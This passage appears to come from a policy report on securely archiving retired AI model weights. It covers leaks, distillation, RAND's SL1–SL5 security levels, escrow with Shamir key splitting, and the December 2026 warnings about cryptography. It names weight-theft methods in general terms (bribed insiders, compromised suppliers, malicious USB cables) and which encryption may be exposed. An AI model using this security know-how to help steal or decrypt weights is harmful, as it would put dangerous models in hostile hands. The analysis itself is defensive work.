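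OpenAI's response also shows how hard it can be to keep track of copies. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the attack and withdrawn researchers' access to it. According to its technical report, the company had locked down the weights of that model's whole family by 23 July, yet on 29 July it identified and shut down another, low-traffic version from the same family. It also moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

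OpenAI had in effect turned a live research model into a restricted archive. Deleting the model instead would also have missed the stray version, so an archive needs a complete list of copies before an emergency.

### Distillation

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many requests and trains another model to imitate the answers. Brown and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from weight theft and report that models distilled through requests alone usually perform much worse than the originals. They also cite 2024 research that recovered a model's exact final layer through an API, which is weight theft, but of only a small part of the weights.

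Nobody can distil an archive copy that stays offline, because it does not answer requests. The distillation risk comes from the public service, so it ends when the developer retires the model, unless the developer keeps offering access, as Anthropic does with Opus 3. Locked rooms and encrypted drives do not reduce that risk. Watermarks help only a little. *ZK-Trace* (2026) reports that some survive distillation but do not identify the individual who leaked the model.

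If competitors have already used distillation to copy a model's most dangerous abilities while it was on sale, a thief who later takes the archive copy gains less, and the theft could do less harm. The thief still gets the model's full performance and any abilities the imitation lacks. The imitation is no better than a successor model as a substitute for the original when repeating an experiment.

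### Thefts that stay hidden

The leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model became known because someone posted the files publicly. A government or criminal group that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft or might choose not to disclose it. The known leaks are therefore better evidence about careless or enthusiastic recipients than about the state attackers who concern RAND. Calculating a leak rate from them would also require knowing how many other recipients kept their copies safe.

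There is no publicly known theft from a dedicated archive of retired weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because such archives are few and new. Anthropic's pledge and the o3 copy at Los Alamos both date from 2025.

A short record without thefts proves little about an archive's security. If ten archives each had a 26% chance of being robbed in a given year, all ten would still escape about one time in twenty. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 years of operation without a theft, counted across all archives combined, and only if their custodians would have noticed any theft.

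## RAND's security levels and how far the leading developers have got

Too few thefts of model weights are publicly known for anyone to judge an archive's security by its record. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* instead rates defences by which attackers they could probably stop, on a scale of five security levels from SL1 to SL5. Officials and journalists now use the scale to compare AI companies, and it is a natural starting point for assessing an archive.

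### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. The rest worked in the security industry, in independent AI research or on insider threats (theft or sabotage by an organisation's own people).

From interviews and published cases, RAND compiled 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees, compromising suppliers and sending in soldiers. RAND included a method only if it found a real case, most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Some methods are cheap; a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

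RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the skill and resources behind them. The categories describe operations rather than organisations, so one government's attacks can fall into two of them. A leading state can run more than 100 of what RAND calls standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

The experts estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND used these estimates to place each defence at the lowest security level where attackers could plausibly use the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states, so a company that is concerned only about criminals can largely ignore them.

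The upper levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also warns that its estimates may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

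### What each level requires

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, encryption of the weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; monitoring of every copy on the network; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
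| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated devices, software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (hardware that hides the weights during use), a ban on unauthorised devices |
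| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software from only the most reliable sources, protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence |

RAND also asks for several independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number increases because a leading state may know of dozens of software flaws that nobody has reported to the manufacturers, and it can use them to break through one layer after another.

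On RAND's scale, strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A disconnected drive in a library cupboard is well protected against remote hackers, but a burglar or a bribed caretaker could steal it. The drive would not reach even SL2, however well it was encrypted, because SL2 requires guards and a visitor log.

### Copies, people and offline storage

From SL2 upwards, RAND advises companies to gather all copies of their weights on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems". It calls this step critical because many other protections depend on it. A company needs to know where each copy is to guard it or delete it later. RAND does not set a maximum number of copies.

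RAND wants companies to reduce the number of employees with authorised access to the weights, but its experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To ease this conflict, RAND suggests restricted software that lets staff work with a model but gives them little opportunity to copy its files.

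RAND calls for isolated storage at SL4 and complete disconnection only at SL5. It wrote this advice for developers, with five settings in mind: training, research, internal use, a public API, and a model that another organisation runs on its own premises. Long-term storage is not among them. The advice fits an archive copy well if the copy is kept in the developer's central store, where the same people already guard the other copies. A copy at a university is closest to the on-premises setting, and the university would have to build its own version of nearly every control.

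### Work since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The main obstacle was that companies serve their models to customers over the internet. RAND thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it called for new hardware that would let companies serve a model without exposing its weights. An archive kept offline avoids this obstacle, but it would still need trusted suppliers and staff.

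Anthropic has started research in this direction. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, describes a public list of nonbinding goals that includes "moonshot" projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page in April that it had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's reasons for the new policy, which cites RAND's conclusion about state attackers, Anthropic may be unable to meet the higher standards without outside help.

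RAND's newer guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is more basic. For deployed models, it recommends encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, restricting access by role, and keeping the files on secure servers instead of local devices. It links each control to common threats, such as model theft, rather than to a level of attacker capability. An archivist could use it as a first checklist, but much of its advice on weights already appears in SL1 and SL2.

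### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

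Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, but outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as defences, so the true level could be higher or lower. The reviews also graded whole companies (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026), and a company may protect some of its models or storage sites better than others.

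Other evidence suggests that the grade is roughly right. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the security of frontier AI companies at about SL3. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. The incident shows that attackers do not need a government's budget or a large team to get inside. It does not prove that OpenAI falls short of SL3, because breaking into one part of a company is much easier than reaching its weights.

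Anthropic has also described the limits of its own security. In May 2025 it began using a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for its more capable models. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic wrote the standard and decides what it covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page report from the company, explains that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic listed sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws as out of scope. It added that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

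ASL-3 also appears to require less protection against some employees than RAND's SL3. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates and expects an SL3 system to stop both. Anthropic's standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but in May 2025 Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state has compromised. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3, which would be consistent with the grade in the newspaper's report.

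According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. The company retired Opus 4 in June 2026, so the admission applies to at least one model that now exists mainly as an archive copy.

The risk report lists ten controls on weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, and hourly identity checks for those with the most powerful cloud accounts. Some of these resemble measures that RAND places above SL3, so a company can be stronger in some areas, and weaker in others, than its overall level suggests. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version and, the blogger notes, did not reveal which six.

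Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. The company keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. And as companies block other ways of copying a model, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. An offline archive avoids the first problem but not the third, because a retired model can no longer be distilled and anyone who wants it has to steal it. Fewer thieves are likely to want it, though, when newer models are available.

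States are already interested in the companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

### Requirements that an offline archive could meet more easily

Companies have commercial reasons to stop at SL3. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. An archive doesn't develop models, so it could adopt most of these measures with much less disruption.

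Isolation is the clearest example. At SL5, RAND would have staff refuse to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault. A company that followed this rule could lose customers during a breakdown, whereas an archive would only have to postpone an experiment.

The disputes among RAND's experts also matter less for an archive. They disagreed about whether a cap on outgoing data would harm legitimate work, and whether a company could manage with only a few dozen authorised people. A vault sends out no data for months at a time and needs only enough people to open it and check the drives. Surveillance is also simpler because any unscheduled visit to a vault is suspicious, whereas a thief's activity on a busy research system can resemble the work of hundreds of engineers.

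Several of RAND's measures are unnecessary for a model that nobody can query. At SL3 and above, developers have to detect malicious requests, limit how many answers one account can obtain, and eventually make every answer take the same time so that response times reveal nothing about the model.

An old model may also face less determined attackers. Even the most capable states can run only a few top-priority operations at once, and they are unlikely to use one to steal a model several generations behind those on sale. SL4 might be enough for such a model, unless it has a dangerous ability that newer public models lack.

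Some requirements, however, are harder to meet offline. SL3 calls for very frequent software updates, and on an isolated system someone has to carry each update in by hand, which gives malware a way in. Leaving the system unpatched and relying on its isolation is probably safer for an archive that only stores files, because the machines need very little software.

SL5 also prohibits any backup method of recovering encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. An archive that loses its key could lose the model permanently, while a company that holds several copies may only be inconvenienced. Splitting the key among custodians by Shamir's method would reduce that danger without giving anyone a separate means of access.

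All these advantages disappear when someone loads the weights onto a working machine. An archive that kept its vault at close to SL4 but ran its experiments at SL2 would have only SL2 protection whenever researchers used it.

### Requirements that a university or library would struggle to meet

The remaining requirements mostly concern people, buildings and money, and an outside institution would find them harder to meet than a wealthy AI company does. At SL2, qualified security staff must be available at all times. At SL3, an organisation needs guards or locks at all hours, frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices, and a security team with experience of state-sponsored groups. It must also hire an elite outside team to attempt break-ins, including some that start with an employee's access.

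Universities host visitors, students, temporary staff and contractors, any of whom might give an attacker a way in. RAND describes how thieves reached the American retailer Target by first breaking into the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning. At SL3, an archive would have to make its suppliers meet its own security standard, which few university departments can do.

SL4 conflicts more directly with academic life. It includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of anyone with influence over the organisation, and a ban on access by third parties. An archive for outside researchers would have to reinterpret the ban, perhaps by treating approved visitors as temporary staff and vetting them as such. SL5 would require protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. A nuclear weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, which already runs o3 on a classified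 network, has much of this protection in place, but its entry requirements would exclude most of the people who want to repeat experiments on old models.

Funding may be the greatest difficulty. RAND notes that costs rise steeply with each level, and an archive must pay them for as long as it holds the weights. A university could build a vault with a five-year grant, but it would still have to pay for guards, inspections and replacement equipment every year after the grant ended. RAND also expects its benchmarks to change, so a vault that met SL3 in 2026 might fall below it within a decade even if it were well maintained.

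Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological misuse were off for 11 months for all traffic from its roughly 50,000 human-feedback contractors. According to the summary, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. The failure did not expose any weights, but it happened at a company with a large security staff and constant traffic. A broken alarm could go undetected for longer in an archive that people open twice a year, so an archive would need to test its alarms on a schedule.

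The institution's location also matters. For its security levels, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. Weights are considerably harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services break into organisations there. If universities in several countries each hold a copy, the archive is exposed to several governments.

### Should an archive match the developer's security?

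One simple rule would be to require an outside archive to be at least as secure as the developer. This would prevent the worst outcome, in which thieves avoid a well-defended company and steal the same files from a poorly defended campus. It would have ruled out the way Meta distributed LLaMA, since few of the approved researchers could have protected the files as well as Meta did.

The rule does not stop the total risk from growing as archives are added. If the developer and an independent archive each have a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the combined risk is almost 2%. With ten such archives, all of them complying, it is 10.5%. If each of the ten had to be ten times safer than the developer, the combined risk would be about 2%.

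The risk also depends on whether the archive's copy is an additional one. If a developer transferred the weights to an equally secure archive and erased its own files, the yearly risk would stay the same, apart from the danger of the transfer. Anthropic has pledged to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. While it keeps that pledge, it cannot erase its own files, so every deposit of those weights with an outside archive would create an additional copy.

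The rule is also weak because it copies the developer's standard, which may be too low. If Anthropic and OpenAI are at about SL3, an archive that matches them would probably stop most criminals but not a capable state. The developer's standard may also vary between models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the weaker ASL-2 protections because it judged the model well below the level of danger that calls for ASL-3.

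A second copy makes little difference if a state can almost certainly steal the developer's own, because it adds risk only in cases where the developer's copy survives. If a state had a 90% chance of success against each of the two sites, the archive would add only nine percentage points to the chance of theft. If the chance were 20%, the archive would add 16 points, and nobody knows which figure is closer to reality. The difference may also grow with time, because developers may improve their defences or delete old models, and an archive that had settled for SL3 could then become the easiest place to steal from.

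An archive could not easily tell whether it complied. Anthropic withholds details of its controls for good reason, and it disputes an assessment by RAND, which invented the scale. An archive would have even less information than RAND. SL3 describes the attackers that a system can probably resist. It does not measure yearly risk, because attackers can target one site far more often than another at the same level.

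A better rule would name the attackers that the archive must be able to stop, based on the harm the model could do, and would have inspectors with full access check whether it can. A well-run university might qualify to hold a model that could help only petty criminals, but an archive would need at least SL4 to hold one that a hostile state would badly want. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that level, by their own account or that of outside reviewers, so for now the safest course for such a model is for the developer to keep the weights offline and create no outside copy.

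## Depositing encrypted weights with an outside custodian

If a developer keeps the only copies of a retired model, researchers depend on the developer to stay in business and keep granting access. Escrow is an established way to reduce this kind of dependence. The owner deposits something with an outside custodian, who releases it or gives access to it on conditions agreed in advance. For example, companies that buy software sometimes require its maker to put the source code in escrow so they can maintain the program if the maker goes bankrupt.

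A deposit adds much less risk if the custodian holds only an encrypted file and other people hold the key.

### Proposals for escrow

In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Nature Communications, 2024), Johnson and Obradovich called on developers and policymakers to devise better ways of retiring commercial models. In the abstract, they accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, and weigh this against preserving the technology and letting scientists study successive versions. They do not name a custodian or a security standard there. The LessWrong essay *AI model history is being lost* describes the article as the only notable discussion of the problem its author had found.

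A more specific proposal comes from AI testing. Developers publish safety results when they release a model, but outsiders cannot confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The developer would therefore include a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, in each model's published name. It would record the safety tests on hardware that can prove what code it runs. It would also put a copy with the same hash as the deployed model in escrow and commit to a schedule for revealing it. The weights might become public, for instance, once openly available models surpassed the old one on every risk that evaluators track.

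That proposal is precise about which file goes into escrow and fairly precise about when it is released, but it does not specify who would hold the file, how many copies there would be or how the holder would protect them.

The release condition is sensible because it delays release until a theft would add almost no risk. But someone must still judge when that point has come, and if the list of tracked risks omitted a dangerous ability, the mistake would be permanent. If the release date is far off, the custodian must also guard the file for many years.

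### A published hash without a deposit

A developer could instead keep the weights, publish the same kind of hash of them, and sign a contract to run experiments that an independent panel approved. This design adds no copy and no new trust boundary.

A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash also reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the developer publishes the hash on the day of release, anyone who later checks the weights against it can detect whether the developer has substituted another version.

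It is difficult to check that the published hash belongs to the model researchers are questioning, because a developer could publish the hash of one file and answer with another. An inspector could watch staff calculate the hash and load the file. Researchers could also save a set of questions and exact answers before the model is retired, then ask the same questions years later. For the answers to match word for word, the developer would have to make the model deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. A third method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the model with the published hash produced a particular answer, without revealing anything about the weights.

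The hash should also cover the code, hidden instructions and settings, because replication depends on them too. A developer can hash each component, list the hashes and publish a hash of the list.

None of this helps if the developer refuses to cooperate. It might consider an experiment embarrassing or too expensive, and paying damages for breach of contract could cost less than running the model. A hash can show whether a surviving copy is intact, but it cannot restore a lost file. Bankruptcy is the worst case, because an administrator may be able to abandon a contract that costs money and leave researchers as unpaid creditors. Anthropic's pledge has the same weakness.

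Researchers would also have to show their experiments to the developer they were studying. This hardly matters for many replications, but a developer that knew the questions in advance could prepare for them.

### Choosing a custodian

An outside deposit protects against these failures but creates another copy. Possible custodians differ mainly in who works for them, which government has power over them and how long they are likely to last.

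| Custodian | Insiders | Jurisdiction | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Mostly people who can already reach the original | The same as for the original | The archive may fail too |
| Government AI institute | Officials and visiting researchers, with some vetting | One government, which may want to use the model | Survives, but depends on budgets and elections |
| National laboratory | Vetted staff on supervised sites | One government, with strict secrecy rules | Likely to survive for decades |
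| Library | Many staff and contractors, usually with little vetting | Local courts and public-records law | Likely to survive, with little experience of AI |
| Commercial escrow agent | A small staff bound by contract | Courts wherever it operates, and any new owner | Survives at first, but needs fees and may itself fail |

National laboratories offer the best security but the worst access, as the earlier case of o3 at Los Alamos suggests. Libraries are the most accessible but the least secure. They are good at keeping things for a long time, but a talk published by the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, describes preserving AI systems as something "we've barely even begun to think about". Storing encrypted weights would be easier for a library, because it would have to keep the file intact but never run it.

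A commercial agent has experience holding material that it does not operate. But a developer that pays the fee each year will stop paying if it collapses, which is when researchers need the deposit. To avoid this, the developer would have to pay decades of fees in advance, perhaps into a trust.

An intelligence service with the power to order a custodian to hand over readable weights would not need to steal them. Depositing the weights in another country only changes which government can issue such orders. Encryption helps here too, because a custodian that has never held the key can give a court only the encrypted file.

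No institution in the table is strong on every count, but an encrypted deposit does not need one that is. A library could store the encrypted file while a laboratory, a university and an escrow agent each held part of the key.

### How an encrypted deposit works

An encrypted deposit uses two keys. The first locks the weights and the second locks the first.

1. The developer packs the weights, code and settings together, publishes the hash of the package and signs it digitally, so that anyone can later confirm who deposited it.
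2. A computer generates a random key of 256 bits and encrypts the package. This is symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks the file. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys, far too many to try.
3. The developer encrypts that key with a second one, a step called wrapping. The wrapped key is tiny and can travel with the file.
4. The developer splits the second key into shares, gives one to each holder and erases every whole copy of both keys.
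5. To open the deposit, enough holders combine their shares on an isolated machine, recover the second key, unwrap the first and decrypt the package. They then check the hash.

The second key makes it easier to respond when a holder resigns or a court seizes a share. The other holders can replace that key and re-encrypt only the first key with the new one, instead of re-encrypting terabytes of weights.

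For the split, the developer can use Shamir's method, which hides a secret in a curve. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret number 7. The developer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five shares are the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The holders of the first three can calculate the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can do a similar calculation. Two holders cannot, because for every possible secret there is a curve of this type that passes through their two points. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with only two shares, so no advance in computing or mathematics would help that person find it.

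Protecting the readable model at the last step is a matter for the hardware that runs it.

### Three shares out of five

Suppose each of the five shares has an independent 2% chance per year of falling into a thief's hands. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.000078,

or about 0.008%. The factor of 10 is the number of ways to choose three shares from five. The thief also needs the encrypted file, so the chance of losing the model in that year is lower still.

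The key can also be lost. Holders die, misplace smart cards and forget passwords. If three of the five shares are lost, nobody can decrypt the file. The table compares different thresholds, assuming that each share independently has a 2% chance of being lost each year.

| Shares needed to open | Thief gets enough shares in a year | Holders lose the key in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of five | 0.4% | 0.00008% |
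| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Any four of five | 0.00008% | 0.4% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

Requiring all five shares would be a poor choice for an archive, since losing any one of them would make the key unrecoverable, and that would probably happen within a decade. Requiring three of the five balances the risk of losing the key against the risk that someone obtains enough shares to reconstruct it without authorization.

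These figures cover a single year, but a thief can collect shares over many years. At 2% a year, each share has a 33% chance of compromise within 20 years, and the chance that a thief gets three or more rises to about 21%. Holders can reduce this risk by regularly replacing all the shares. Shamir observed in 1979 that a new curve can hide the same secret, and old shares do not combine with new ones. If the holders meet every year to replace the shares and destroy the old set, the 20-year figure falls to about 0.16%. They would also discover lost shares while there were still enough to replace them.

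The calculation also treats the holders as independent. If one institution holds two of the five shares and a single break-in exposes both, the yearly chance of compromise rises from 0.008% to 0.12%. If all five holders use the same brand of secure device, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw in it, the total rises to just over 1%, which removes nearly all the benefit of splitting the key. The holders should therefore use different equipment and suppliers, and no three should be in the same country, where one government could collect enough shares by court order.

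The developer can hold one share of the decryption key without being able to stop the other holders from using theirs. This adds almost no risk while the developer keeps the original weights, because anyone who breaks into its systems could steal those directly.

### The warnings of December 2026

The arithmetic above holds only if a thief cannot open the file without the shares. In December 2026, two announcements cast doubt on the security of some encryption methods that a deposit might use.

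On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. NSA (2026) explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a joint statement the same day, NSA and two other US cyber agencies judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

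Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards use different mathematics. The two companies had planned to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

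Neither the government nor the companies have officially named the affected algorithms. NIST (2026) issued a statement on 3 December promising a faster timetable for withdrawing older standards, but according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the statement did not name the algorithms.

NSA's technical guidance tells operators to look for several older cryptographic methods, including some that websites use widely, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noted that the guidance flagged most elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key encryption, but accepted RSA, an older method, and a larger curve called P-384 as stopgaps. He inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also suspected an attack that works on ordinary computers, because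 the agencies mentioned no leap in quantum hardware.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys in its earlier guidance, so it could have produced the same list without any new attack. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has since heard from a source he trusts that P-256, one of the smaller curves, is broken in the cryptographer's sense, which doesn't necessarily mean that a practical attack exists. This supports Valsorda's view, but it is second-hand.

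Experts also disagree about RSA. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem on which RSA depends. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was more cautious after being briefed on the findings. He told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. An archive loses little by following Prince's advice, since it would have to replace both methods eventually.

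On 30 November, Anthropic caused some confusion by publishing four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards: ML-KEM, which protects keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack both standards, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. Independent cryptographers cited by Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, say the new attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), advice from the security consultancy Latacora, adds that the speedup appears only on much larger problems than the standards use.

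*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. This doubt matters more for an archive meant to last for decades than for a website.

### Theft now, decryption later

An intruder who copies an encrypted deposit cannot use it immediately, but can keep it until someone finds a way to decrypt it. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

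Bellovin points out that most people need not worry much about someone decrypting their data decades from now. The NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, whereas few people will care who can read their shopping history by then. Archived weights are more like the NSA's secrets, because an archive is supposed to keep them for decades and some, such as those of a model that can help make a pathogen, may stay dangerous throughout.

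It matters a great deal whether the developer wrapped the first key with another symmetric key or with public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock something with a public key but only the matching private key can open it. Public-key encryption lets a developer make new deposits for years without calling the holders together, but its security rests on the difficulty of calculating the private key from the public one.

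If an attack makes that calculation practical, the thief can work out the private key without any of the five holders' shares, then unwrap the first key and decrypt the weights. The 0.008% in the earlier example is therefore only the risk of theft through the holders.

Suppose a library has a 1% chance each year of having a copy of the encrypted file and its wrapped key stolen, and an attack on the wrapping method appears after ten years. There is then a 9.6% chance that a thief already has everything needed to open the deposit. Improving the library's encryption in the eleventh year would not protect a copy that had already been stolen.

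### Which parts are exposed

The post-quantum standards replace public-key encryption and digital signatures, and NSA's advice focuses on finding them. From what has been disclosed so far, these are the parts of a deposit at risk. The affected algorithms have not yet been officially named, so the table is inferred.

| Part of the deposit | Apparent position | Possible result of a break |
|---|---|---|
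| Weights under a random 256-bit symmetric key | No weakness disclosed | The thief reads the weights |
| First key wrapped with a symmetric key | No weakness disclosed | The thief reads the weights |
| First key wrapped with RSA or an elliptic curve | Possibly exposed | The thief reads the weights without any shares |
| Shares made by Shamir's method | Safe from mathematical attack below the threshold | None |
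| Shares or keys sent over an ordinary internet connection | Possibly exposed if someone recorded the traffic | The thief collects shares, or the key itself |
| Older digital signatures | Possibly exposed | An impostor forges deposits, approvals or software updates |
| Published hash | No weakness disclosed | An impostor substitutes another file |

Forged signatures could let an attacker pass off an altered model as the original, or install malicious software on the machine where the holders combine their shares. But they do not decrypt a file that someone stole years ago. Hurst notes that adding a new, safer signing key is not enough if machines still accept the old one.

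Developers can easily overlook the channel used to send the key shares. A developer might use only symmetric encryption for the deposit but email the five shares over connections protected by elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone who recorded three of those messages could someday break that protection and recover the key. Delivering the shares by hand avoids this risk.

### Re-protecting a deposit

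An archivist should first list every place where the deposit relies on public-key cryptography, including the devices in the vault. The NSA warns that the signature checks built into some hardware are difficult or impossible to update, so the archive may have to replace that equipment.

Rewrapping the first key with ML-KEM takes moments, but it protects only against a thief who does not already have the old wrapped key. If that wrapped key was sent over the internet or stored in a backup, the archive should assume that someone may eventually unwrap it, and should encrypt the weights again under a new first key.

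The custodian can encrypt the weights again without exposing them by treating the encrypted file as ordinary data and adding a second layer of symmetric encryption, with a new key that the holders divide among themselves in person. A thief who later took the file would need both keys. At one gigabyte a second, adding a layer to two terabytes takes about half an hour. The custodian must then destroy all copies that have only the old layer, including backups, because the new layer does not protect them.

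If the archive must use public-key encryption, it can combine an old method with a new lattice-based one, so that a thief has to break both. This offers some protection if the lattice-based method turns out to be weaker than expected. Internet companies already combine methods this way for web traffic. For storage, though, it is simplest to avoid public-key wrapping altogether. An archive makes few deposits, so people can carry the key shares to five offices.

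The archivist should replace each signature before anyone can forge it. This means checking the existing signature and hash while they are still trustworthy, signing the package again with ML-DSA, and no longer accepting the old key. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method based on hash functions instead of lattices. Its signatures are large and slow to produce, but this matters little for an archive that signs a few files a year. Printing the hash in several public places adds a check that does not depend on a signature.

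Someone will have to repeat this work whenever the standards change. NIST uses the term crypto agility for the ability to replace cryptographic methods without interrupting operations or weakening security. An archive achieves this partly through design and partly by paying someone to follow news about cryptography. That news may arrive late. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed that it get a "first look" at the findings of any further work.

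Custodians also face different deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum issued in June 2026, ordered federal agencies to speed up the move, and Otto reports that the final date changed from 2035 to 2030. A US government institute or laboratory would therefore have to upgrade its systems, but a private library might not, so the deposit contract should require it. A reasonable deadline for a custodian of Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights would be the first half of 2027, the target both companies have set for themselves.

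Upgrading the encryption does not protect a copy that has already been stolen, so even encrypted weights need to be guarded closely for as long as their theft could do serious harm.

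## Running archived models on hardware that hides the weights

To run an encrypted archived model on ordinary hardware, researchers must decrypt its weights so the processor can multiply them by numbers derived from each question. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine can then copy the weights from its memory.

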